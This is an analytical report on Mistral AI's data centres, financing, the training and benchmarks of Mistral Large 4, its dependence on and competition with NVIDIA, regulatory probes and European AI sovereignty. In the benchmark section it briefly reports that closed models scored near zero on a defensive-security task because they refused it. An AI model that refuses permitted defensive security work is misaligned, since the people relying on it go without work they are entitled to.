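Mistral buys the chips and houses them in buildings that other companies own. The French firm Eclairion owns and runs the main site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel in Essonne, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026). Digital Realty, a large American data centre company, is hosting a smaller cluster on its Paris South campus (Digital Realty, 2026). EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate a data centre in Borlänge, Sweden, in which Mistral leases capacity (EcoDataCenter, 2026).

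| Site | Capacity | Known financing | Building | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | $830 million bank loan for chips | Eclairion | Partly running, with more chips due in the second half of 2026 |
| Les Ulis, also in Essonne | 10 MW | Not disclosed | Digital Realty | Due in the third quarter of 2026, opening not confirmed |
| Borlänge | Not disclosed | €1.2 billion investment | EcoDataCenter | Due in 2027 |
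| Campus AI, France | 1.4 GW at the main facility | Partners include Bpifrance, MGX and NVIDIA | Not disclosed | Planned |

It is unclear how many chips are running at Bruyères-le-Châtel. NVIDIA wrote in June 2026 that Mistral's first deployment was "already operational with 18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems". But Mistral had arranged the loan for 13,800 GB300s only at the end of March, and SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026) expected the facility to come online in the second half of the year.

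The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA was describing the full plan as if Mistral had finished it. In June 2025, NVIDIA said the planned 18,000 chips would be a mixture of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, the type in the GB300. Subtracting the 13,800 GB300s leaves 4,200 older Blackwell chips, slightly more than Mistral used to train Large 4.

The electricity figures are also consistent with this. Stanciuc reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (2026) that training Large 4 took about 10 megawatts for some 4,000 chips. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting equipment. At that rate, 18,000 chips would need 45 megawatts, almost exactly the site's capacity. So Mistral probably had around 4,200 chips running in June, with the rest still to come. In late October, Mistral was still "bringing additional NVIDIA-powered AI infrastructure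 online".

Seven banks provided the loan, which comes to about $60,000 per chip. Most are French, including the state investment bank Bpifrance, and the others are HSBC and Japan's MUFG. Laurent (2026) notes in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* that Mistral did not disclose the terms, and questions who is installing the system. Fluidstack was supposed to help install it but has reportedly shifted its investment plans from France to the United States, and Mistral didn't mention its industrial partners when it announced the loan.

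Eclairion's site can supply up to 60 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *French data center firm Eclairion raises €50m, hosts Mistral AI cluster*, so Mistral may have some room to expand there. The Les Ulis site is for inference, and Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) presents it as a way to control supply directly. Digital Realty announced a 10-megawatt deal with Mistral on the same day in May, and that deal is almost certainly for Les Ulis.

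The Swedish site is Mistral's first AI infrastructure investment outside France, and will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, the generation after Grace Blackwell. EcoDataCenter's release describes the €1.2 billion as an investment in Sweden's digital infrastructure "through a partnership", covering data centres and computing capacity. The sum is not the price Mistral is paying for a building, and the release doesn't divide it between the two companies. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) explicitly describes the arrangement as a lease.

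### Paying for a gigawatt

In June, NVIDIA described a plan for Mistral to have 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by 2027. Mistral's target for 2030 is 1 gigawatt, more than 18 times the combined capacity of the two sites near Paris.

A gigawatt would power 400,000 chips at 2.5 kilowatts each. At $60,000 per chip, they would cost $24 billion, not counting buildings. The figure is rough because newer chips use more power and cost more, and the loan may not have covered the whole price. But it far exceeds the €3 billion Mistral raised in September 2026, so lenders and customers will have to provide most of the money.

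Microsoft is the largest known customer. It will use part of Mistral's expanded European capacity for its own AI development and cloud services, according to the press release in AAP's *Microsoft and Mistral expand strategic partnership*. Tolomia (2026), in *Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal*, reports that the expansion involves thousands of Vera Rubin chips and that Microsoft declined to give the deal's exact value.

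In August, Mistral also began selling European Compute Units. A company commits to buying computing power over several years and can later choose which Mistral Compute products to spend that commitment on. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) presents this as a way for companies to secure more capacity together than any could alone. Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026) lists backers including the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the French public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts and the shipping company CMA CGM.

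That headline implies larger commitments than the evidence supports. The gigawatt is Mistral's target for 2030, and Mistral's announcement doesn't include how much these companies have bought or at what price. Still, signed commitments should make it easier for Mistral to borrow for construction, while the customers take on some of the risk that it builds late.

Mistral Compute will also run other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Customers can choose whether inference runs in Europe or the United States. A hospital that chose Europe would still need to check Mistral's subcontractors, because the terms allow limited data transfers to some subcontractors outside the chosen region. Mistral also has plans outside both regions, and in August it announced a collaboration with HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia (Mistral, 2026).

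Hosted computing may still be a fairly small part of Mistral's sales, since the company said in August that most customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. When it announced its September funding round, Mistral gave no revenue figure and no breakdown between models, services and computing.

Renting out 18,000 chips all year at $3 an hour each would bring in about $473 million. Mistral couldn't earn that much, since it needs many of the chips itself and some would always be idle.

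### Training Large 4

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Its nickname, "Le Chonk", refers to an internet joke from June about "Le Chaton Fat", an imaginary Mistral model that some posts claimed had more than 30 trillion parameters. Franzen reports that Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, called the real model an initial version of the idea and said larger ones would follow.

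Mistral trained the model from scratch rather than starting from an earlier model's parameters. It says it used 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its "own datacenters in Europe". Press reports round this to 4,000 and put the training time at about two months. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of the older H200 chips. It used about a quarter more chips this time, and each can do more than twice as much arithmetic per second.

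Mistral Large 4 takes text and images as input and outputs text. Mistral gave its active parameter count as 49 billion at the preview, while *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 52 billion. The figures may differ in what they include, as the figures for Small 4 do.

Mistral has not published the amount of computation, but the hardware figures allow an estimate:

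1. Sixty days is about 5.18 million seconds.
2. Over that time, 4,000 chips provide about 2.07 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds.
3. At an assumed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The third step is the weakest. The assumed speed is around 40% of a Grace Blackwell chip's theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips never reach that maximum in a large training run because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Training with 8-bit arithmetic would be faster, but Mistral has not disclosed whether it used 8-bit or 16-bit.

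| Change to the assumptions | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3,800 chips | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Half the speed | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| One and a half times the speed | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Three more weeks on the same chips | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |

The last row allows for the reinforcement learning that Mistral did between the preview and the release. Its figure is probably too high, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently.

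A second estimate, based on an assumed amount of training data, is lower. At six operations per active parameter, each token takes about 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations, so 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough for roughly 70 trillion tokens. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on about 26 trillion. If Mistral used a similar amount, pretraining took 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

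Mistral may well have used more data than NVIDIA, especially with 160 languages to cover, and later training also counts towards the threshold. The hardware estimate is still the better guide to what the chips could do in two months, but the true figure could easily be half that.

The final run was fairly cheap for a company of Mistral's size. At $60,000 each, 4,000 chips cost $240 million. If they last four years, two months of use accounts for $10 million of that, and 10 megawatts of electricity for two months might add another $1 million. Salaries, rent and failed experiments cost extra. Once all 13,800 GB300s are running, Mistral could repeat the run in about 17 days even if each one were no faster than the old chips. It therefore doesn't need NVIDIA's DGX Cloud just to get enough computing power for a model of this size.

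### How good it is

Mistral describes Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding. The table covers the version whose weights Mistral released, and all the scores come from charts Mistral published. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench and the Cyber Index as part of its own test collections. FrontierCode is a private benchmark from Cognition, which makes AI coding tools. Mistral measured the refusals itself.

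| Test | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | Kimi K3 (China) | Beam 1.0 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0: would a project accept the code? | 19.7% | 17.8% | 19.3% | 17.3% | 2.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: work at a command line | 41% | 40% | 31% | 21% | 3% |
| Cyber Index: find, reproduce and fix security flaws | 51% | 36% | 57% | 41% | 34% |
| Refusal of harmful cyber requests | 97% | 87% | Not given | 94% | Not given |

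Large 4 leads both coding tests, but by less than half a point in one and one point in the other, which could be chance. It scored 48% on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which combines several tests, and Mistral describes this as effectively tied with GLM-5.3. Large 4 also used 47% fewer tokens per task, which matters more to a company that pays for agents to work for hours.

Mistral also reports a blind comparison by Surge, a company that supplies human graders. The graders preferred Large 4's code to that of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of cases, and to DeepSeek's in 56%. But they preferred Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

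The improvement since the preview is less clear than Mistral suggests. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 28% to 41% in three weeks, but at the preview Mistral reported 49.8% on the whole Coding Agent Index, slightly higher than the later 48%.

That earlier figure is exactly the average of three tests: 61.7% on DeepSWE (long software projects), 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about code) and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. If Artificial Analysis still calculates the index this way, the other two scores must have fallen by about nine points on average. Perhaps the extra training made the model worse at some things, but a change in the testing set-up seems more likely. It is also unclear who measured the preview's Terminal-Bench score, because Mistral credited it to Artificial Analysis in early October and marked it as self-reported three weeks later.

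DeepSWE also shows how much the set-up can matter. At the preview, Mistral compared Large 4's 62% with 61% for GLM-5.3, 57% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 51% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and 44% for Beam. Franzen traced most of the rivals' scores to public sources, but they came from tests with different set-ups. DeepSeek's, for instance, came from a test with OpenAI's Codex harness. The benchmark's own live leaderboard, which selects the best published configurations, differed from Mistral's chart.

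Mistral slightly oversells the security results. In its release summary, it says Large 4 leads open-weight benchmarks in defensive security, but two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%), beat it on the Cyber Index. Large 4 ties with MiMo at 79% on CyberGym-E2E, one part of the index, though. Mistral had reported 82% for the preview, the highest of any model, but closed rivals such as GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have done it.

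Mistral Large 4's lead over American open models looks solid. Beam, from Reflection AI, another founding member of the coalition, trails badly on both coding tests in the table. Muse Spark Open scored only 6% on Terminal-Bench. NVIDIA's Nemotron models do not appear in these coding charts, so readers can't use them to compare the two partners' models.

Mistral also claims to outperform every other European open model. Its coding and security charts don't include any of them, but the claim is easy to believe. The French company LINAGORA used NVIDIA's software to develop the Luciole family, whose largest model has 23 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4 is more than 40 times that size, so Luciole is unlikely to match it.

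Customers can run a compressed version of Large 4 on four B200 chips. At about 4.5 bits per parameter, the weights would take around 560 of the 720 gigabytes of memory available. A bank or a defence ministry could run such a system, but it would be excessive for a task like writing hospital discharge letters.

### What NVIDIA contributed, and the engineering project

NVIDIA's only confirmed contribution to Mistral Large 4 is hardware. The summary of a post that Mistral published on 21 October suggests a larger role, listing "the development of Mistral Large 4" as part of the two companies' existing work. The full text says the companies developed Mistral NeMo together in 2024 and are now developing the coalition's base model, but for Large 4 it mentions only NVIDIA's chips, in data centres that Mistral operates.

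NVIDIA's engineers may have helped tune the training software, as suppliers often do for large customers. But there is no sign that they designed the model, provided its data or shared in decisions about it, and Mistral's post about the preview doesn't credit them with any of this.

In the October post, seven months after the coalition's launch, Mistral still described the base model as joint work with NVIDIA. The post quotes an NVIDIA vice president, so NVIDIA presumably did not object to that description. In June, NVIDIA had described Mistral's contribution to the coalition as "model-development expertise and multimodal capabilities", which suggests that Mistral is helping with images as well as text.

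The post is mainly about a new project on AI for engineering. When a carmaker wants to test a bumper, conventional software divides the car into a huge number of small pieces and calculates the forces on each at every tiny time step. This can take hours for a single design. A physics model learns from earlier simulations and predicts the outcome of a new one much faster, though with less certainty.

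Mistral and NVIDIA want to connect these steps. An agent based on Large 4 could change the shape of the bumper, get a quick prediction from the physics model, and send only the most promising shapes to the full simulation. The results would then be used to further train the physics model. Mistral is contributing its models and methods for generating data, and NVIDIA is contributing software that speeds up the calculations. They also plan to connect Mistral's models to Omniverse, NVIDIA's software for building 3D scenes.

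Mistral already had customers for this kind of work. It bought Emmi, a company with expertise in physics models, in May 2026, and it is working with BMW on crash simulation and with ASML on the design of high-performance parts. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* describes the move as part of a wider strategy to own everything from the computing to the finished application.

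The project's firmest promise is a set of public benchmarks and open datasets. Some benchmarks will test the accuracy of physics models, while others will test whether agents can use engineering tools to complete a long task correctly, and how much time and computing they need. The two companies will write tests for products they sell, so outside engineers will want to check that the tasks don't favour Mistral's models or NVIDIA's chips. Open datasets would let them do this, but the post gives no release date.

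## NVIDIA as Mistral's supplier, investor, partner and competitor

Mistral needs NVIDIA much more than NVIDIA needs Mistral. It buys NVIDIA's chips, has NVIDIA as a shareholder, develops and tunes models with it, and competes with it for customers that want to run an open model themselves. Mistral already depended on NVIDIA before the coalition, but the joint base model adds a new problem because Mistral is now helping to improve a competing product.

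### Supplier

Mistral has built its known data centres around NVIDIA chips and plans to do the same in Sweden. It borrowed $830 million for 13,800 of the chips, which was a large commitment for a company of its size but is less than NVIDIA's revenue in a day.

Mistral can't bargain very hard with NVIDIA. Four direct customers accounted for 61% of NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter to 26 October 2025, according to its filing with American regulators. Direct customers include server makers and distributors that sell to others, so the 61% may include sales of some of Mistral's chips.

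Mistral could buy other chips for inference, since its models already run on AMD hardware. Training would be harder to move because Mistral's engineers have tuned their software for NVIDIA's systems, and much of the industry's code relies on CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips. Mistral could rewrite the code, but it would lose time while its competitors kept training.

### Investor

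NVIDIA invested in Mistral's September 2025 funding round, which raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The chip-equipment maker ASML put in €1.3 billion of that, according to Mistral's law firm, Orrick (2025). NVIDIA and six other investors supplied the remaining €400 million, so NVIDIA bought at most 3.4% of Mistral in that round.

ASML bought about 11% of Mistral. It became the largest shareholder and gained a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025). Neither Mistral nor NVIDIA has announced a similar seat for NVIDIA.

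Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists NVIDIA among the investors that already held shares before that round. NVIDIA invested again in September 2026, as one of 23 investors that Mistral AI named. Investors in the 2026 round bought roughly 14% of the company in total, and NVIDIA was not one of the three lead investors. This suggests that NVIDIA holds a few per cent of Mistral AI, though neither company has published the figure.

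Other investors and banks have supplied most of Mistral's money, so a common worry about NVIDIA's investments is a minor issue here. The worry is that the money comes back to NVIDIA as chip orders, which makes demand look stronger than it is. NVIDIA also backs Mistral's rivals on a much larger scale. In the same 2025 filing, it disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, far more than Mistral raised from all its investors in September 2026.

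Awkwardly for Europe, public money may end up with NVIDIA. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that one of the lead investors was the Scaleup Europe Fund, a roughly €5 billion fund that the European Commission set up so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad. Mistral plans to use part of the round to expand its computing capacity, which so far has meant buying from NVIDIA.

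### Partner and competitor

The two companies have worked together on Mistral NeMo, the coalition's base model and the tuning of Mistral's own releases. NVIDIA reported in December 2025 that Mistral Large 3 achieved ten times the performance on its GB200 NVL72 system as on the older H200. NVIDIA didn't separate the effect of the tuning from that of the newer hardware, and the result helps NVIDIA promote the hardware as well as the model.

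NVIDIA offers Nemotron to the kind of company that Mistral wants as a customer. In October 2026 Briski said the companies working with Nemotron models and datasets included France's Dassault Systèmes, Germany's SAP, Shopify, and Salesforce, whose investment arm owns part of Mistral. Briski also listed the professional services firms Accenture and EY.

The list doesn't show that Mistral lost any of these companies. A large company may use one model for coding and another for customer service, and "working with" could mean a small trial. But Mistral and NVIDIA are clearly competing for the same budgets, and Nemotron is a strong alternative. Nemotron 3 Super scored nine points higher than Mistral Small 4 on Artificial Analysis' index when both were new.

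NVIDIA also has an advantage unrelated to quality, because unlike Mistral, it can profit from a free model through chip sales.

### Why a chipmaker gives models away

Cheaper models tend to increase demand for the chips that run them. An insurer that pays nothing for the weights can spend more on hardware, and one that couldn't afford AI before may start using it. Fortune (2026) also says that open-weight models can spread AI around the world and so increase sales for companies like NVIDIA.

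This can't be the whole explanation, because developers of closed models also buy enormous numbers of chips. But a few giant buyers can negotiate on price, and some, such as Google, can afford to design their own chips. Open models let NVIDIA spread its sales over many smaller customers, such as hospitals and insurers, that can do neither and have little choice but to buy a finished product.

NVIDIA presents models and hardware together to investors as well. In a single item in its August 2026 results, it announced both a national AI infrastructure project with the Japanese government and the use of Nemotron by Japanese organisations. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, expects AI agents to create "durable compute demand". He told ITPro that openness matters to companies more for long-term control and the ability to make different systems work together than for cost savings alone.

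The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* suggests that NVIDIA is also trying to keep developers on its hardware and respond to the popularity of Chinese open models. The first aim fits NVIDIA's habit of tuning its models and number formats for its own chips.

In July 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, NVIDIA and Microsoft led a group of companies that published a letter calling for "a strong, open ecosystem" in the United States. Yet Jensen Huang called the new Chinese models "excellent", according to ITPro. NVIDIA makes money when someone runs Kimi on its chips, so Chinese models threaten it mainly if developers start tuning them for other companies' hardware.

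### The reported $26 billion

In March 2026 the press reported that NVIDIA would spend $26 billion over five years on open models. The Decoder attributed the figure to a financial filing and wrote that executives had confirmed the plans to WIRED.

The figure almost certainly comes from NVIDIA's filing for the quarter to 26 October 2025, but the relevant passage doesn't mention open models. It covers "multi-year cloud service agreement commitments", meaning that NVIDIA has agreed to rent computing from cloud companies. AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* makes the same link and notes that the total had been $12.6 billion a quarter earlier. The filing gives this payment schedule:

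| NVIDIA's fiscal year (ends in January) | Payments due |
|---|---|
| 2026, last quarter only | $1 billion |
| 2027 | $6 billion |
| 2028 | $6 billion |
| 2029 | $5 billion |
| 2030 | $4 billion |
| 2031 and later | $4 billion |

NVIDIA expected to use the agreements to "support our research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". Its research includes training Nemotron, but also work on chips, robots and self-driving cars, and outside customers use DGX Cloud. The total could also fall, because the cloud companies may sell some of the capacity to others.

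The executives' confirmation is reasonable evidence that NVIDIA plans to spend heavily on open models. The filing doesn't support the claim that all $26 billion is for such models, and it doesn't cover salaries or data. By August 2026 the commitments had grown to $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

Even if NVIDIA spent all $6 billion due in fiscal 2027 on open models, it could easily justify the expense. Its main chip business made about 70 cents of operating profit per dollar of sales in the quarter of the filing, so it would need $8.6 billion of extra sales to recover the money. Data centre sales were $89 billion in the quarter NVIDIA reported in August, or $356 billion a year at that rate, so an increase of 2.4% would be enough. Nobody outside NVIDIA can tell whether open models produce that increase.

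Training the joint model with Mistral would cost less than 0.1% of the $26 billion, even at $18 million, the higher of the two earlier estimates.

### The case that the partnership strengthens Mistral

The coalition's most obvious benefit to Mistral is computing. Mistral is working on a model that trains on DGX Cloud, which leaves its own chips free for other work. A close relationship might also help it get new chips early, though NVIDIA hasn't announced any priority for Mistral. Mistral has already trained Large 4 on its own machines, however, so the coalition saves it some computing but doesn't give it a new ability.

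NVIDIA also brings customers to Mistral. Companies that already use NVIDIA's software can find Small 4 in NVIDIA's catalogue. But the catalogue also includes NVIDIA's own Nemotron models, and NVIDIA decides which models to promote.

Early tuning helps Mistral in a similar way. If a new model runs well on the day it comes out, companies can test it while people are still talking about it. But much of NVIDIA's tuning goes into vLLM and SGLang, which are both open source. Makers of similar models can use a good part of that work, so Mistral may be only a few weeks ahead.

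The most ambitious argument is that Mistral could help set a standard. In *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Briski quotes Mensch as saying that open models should be "the basis for building all the AI software in the world". If Nemotron 4 used Mistral's architecture, thousands of engineers would learn how to run and adapt it, and toolmakers would support it, which would make Mistral's own models easier to adopt. Nemotron has the reach for this, with more than 45 million downloads by March 2026, although one user can download a model many times.

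This benefit depends on whose design the companies use, which neither has disclosed. If Nemotron 4 follows NVIDIA's architecture, Mistral may have helped to popularise a standard it doesn't control.

### The case that it weakens Mistral

The most serious objection is that Mistral is using some of its best skills to help a competitor. Few companies know how to design and train a large model well. If Mistral's researchers find a way to make the joint model cheaper to run, NVIDIA can use it in Nemotron 4 and offer that model for free to a company that might have paid Mistral.

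Mistral can reasonably reply that NVIDIA built Nemotron 3 without a joint base model and would have built Nemotron 4 anyway. If Mistral had refused to join, it would have given up the computing and the publicity and still had to compete with Nemotron 4. Its engineers can also learn from NVIDIA's, and neither company has announced that the arrangement is exclusive. Mistral released Large 4 under its own licence seven months after joining the coalition, so membership evidently hasn't stopped it from keeping valuable work for itself.

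The strength of this reply depends on what Mistral shares. Lending a few engineers and a general design would do it little harm, but sharing its private training data or its best unpublished methods could harm it considerably. The companies have published no terms, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

The other objection is that Mistral's customers choose an open model partly to avoid depending on one vendor, but the fastest version, the easiest container and the recommended hardware all steer them toward NVIDIA. Each joint release makes choosing NVIDIA a little more convenient than the alternatives.

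Anyone can run the weights on other chips without NVIDIA's permission. But a hospital with two engineers will probably choose NVIDIA because it is easier, and moving later means testing everything again. Many customers will therefore never switch.

The partnership probably helps Mistral for now. Mistral needs NVIDIA's chips whether or not it joins the coalition, and the computing and attention it gets from the partnership are useful. The risk is greater over several years. If free Nemotron models stay as good as Mistral's, Mistral's models will be harder to sell, and it will have to make its money from services and computing. It will still be buying the equipment for its computing business from NVIDIA.

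### What competition authorities are looking at

Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic are investigating NVIDIA, though none appears to have questioned its partnership with Mistral.

The American inquiry that affects Mistral most directly concerns NVIDIA's $12.9 billion agreement to buy Hugging Face, where Mistral publishes its weights. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). NVIDIA could, for instance, show Nemotron first in search results or make its own chips the default for running a model.

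NVIDIA has promised to keep Hugging Face open and says it will work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Mistral could publish its models elsewhere if it had to, as it did in 2023 when it released its first model with only a download link, but it would probably reach fewer developers.

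The Justice Department's questions come alongside a broader investigation that began under President Biden. Stan reports that the broader investigation covers NVIDIA's stakes in other companies and whether NVIDIA has pressured chip buyers. Mistral buys NVIDIA's chips and NVIDIA owns shares in Mistral, but there is no public sign that Mistral is part of the investigation.

France's competition authority is also investigating NVIDIA. In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, it raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the case was almost complete, but it was still open in late October. A finding against NVIDIA could lead to a fine or to changes in how it does business, and the changes would help Mistral more.

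On 4 December 2026, France hosted a meeting of the G7's competition authorities about the key inputs for AI, as Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026) announced. The Hugging Face deal will probably face questions in Brussels as well. Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) predicted significant regulatory concern because of the deal's size and implications for European control over AI.

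### Two companies selling sovereignty

Mistral markets itself on European independence. In October 2026 NVIDIA made a very similar pitch, under a headline about advancing "Europe's sovereign intelligence". Briski argued that organisations can customise open models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. Six weeks later, in Washington, NVIDIA announced the Nemotron 4 preview as part of an effort "to advance U.S. technology leadership".

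NVIDIA was adjusting its message to the audience, but the two claims can both be true. A German manufacturer that downloads Nemotron controls its copy, and NVIDIA can't switch it off remotely. But NVIDIA, an American company, still decides what the next version will be like and sells the chips that run it.

Mistral's definition of sovereignty leaves a similar gap, since it requires computing to be "private and predictable" but doesn't require European chips. Mensch took a broader view when he warned the National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or risk long-term dependence on American companies for models, chips, energy and data centres. *歐洲搶 AI 主權 Mistral AI峰會成法國算力保衛戰起點* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report that covers the warning, also says that insisting on local suppliers could raise companies' costs and turn into protectionism.

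European leaders disagree about whether Europe needs its own frontier models. In his October essay "Build or surrender", summarised in KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026), Mensch argues that leaving the best models to the United States and China would be a fundamental mistake and would repeat what happened with the internet. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, quotes him saying "We need our own models" and reports Mensch's warning that Europe would otherwise get the "leftovers".

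Max Junestrand, chief executive of the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and that Europe should build applications on models it buys from others. According to KIberblick, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also leans towards using AI rather than building the most advanced models.

They all have a commercial or political interest in the answer. Mensch, for example, sells models, and Junestrand buys them. But in June 2026, days before a G7 summit in France, the United States tightened access to Anthropic's top models. This gave Mensch's side a useful example of how a company that builds its product on someone else's hosted model can lose access through a decision it has no say in. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European AI sovereignty as the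 "obsession" of that week.

This example supports open weights more clearly than it supports Mistral, because a downloaded copy of Nemotron would also have kept working. Mistral's particular advantage is that, as a French company, it could still train the next model if American models became unavailable. But it needs chips to do that, and it can't currently get enough of them without NVIDIA.

Mistral seems to think Europe can still gain ground in the rest of the infrastructure. In July it urged France to reserve cheap electricity for European AI companies, according to *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms* (Chang, 2026). It argued that American companies would otherwise buy French power and sell it back as expensive AI services. The same argument applies to chips, since NVIDIA, an American company, already earns much of what Mistral spends on its data centres.

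### What American law could change

American law could affect Mistral's customers through their data or through the supply of technology.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 can require a company under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. NVIDIA doesn't control the data on a chip just because it made the chip, so a hospital that runs Small 4 on its own machines doesn't expose its records to the Act by buying NVIDIA hardware. The risk depends on whether the company running the service is under American jurisdiction. 葉 (2026) points out in *Mistral AI 力圖擺脫美國雲端依賴 搶攻歐洲主權AI市場* that Mistral promotes independence from American infrastructure but distributes its models through Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's clouds.

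Export rules determine who may buy or use certain American technology. The table shows how both kinds of law apply to four ways a European customer might obtain AI.

| Arrangement | Could an American order reach the data? | What could new export rules interrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's weights on the customer's own NVIDIA chips | Not through NVIDIA's role as chipmaker | New and replacement chips |
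| Nemotron's weights on the customer's own NVIDIA chips | Same as above | The same, and possibly future Nemotron models |
| Mistral's data centres in France | Possibly, because Mistral also does business in the United States | Mistral's expansion and repairs |
| Mistral's models on an American cloud | Yes | Possibly the cloud service itself |

The first two rows are nearly identical. For a customer who mainly wants to keep patient records away from American courts, running Nemotron on its own premises is about as good as running Small 4 there, and both are safer than using Mistral through an American cloud.

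France's SecNumCloud and Germany's C5 are security standards for cloud services, and 葉 writes that public bodies and regulated industries that use them often favour local suppliers. The EU is also working on sovereignty requirements for sensitive sectors such as banking, energy and healthcare, which may soon limit some customers' choice of supplier. Rules like these would help Mistral Compute compete with American clouds, but would do little to reduce its dependence on NVIDIA unless they also covered the origin of chips. Mistral itself would have trouble meeting a rule on chip origin.

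Recent American enforcement has focused on China. Martindale (2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*) reports that the United States has been closing routes for smuggling chips there. Mistral isn't the target, but it could face more checks on who uses its chips because it rents out computing power.

A general limit on exports to allies would be far more serious, and the United States has come fairly close to imposing one. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped imports of advanced AI chips for most countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply with its main requirements. The rule largely exempted 18 partners, including France and Sweden, where Mistral is building, but not Saudi Arabia, where Mistral has since announced its collaboration with HUMAIN.
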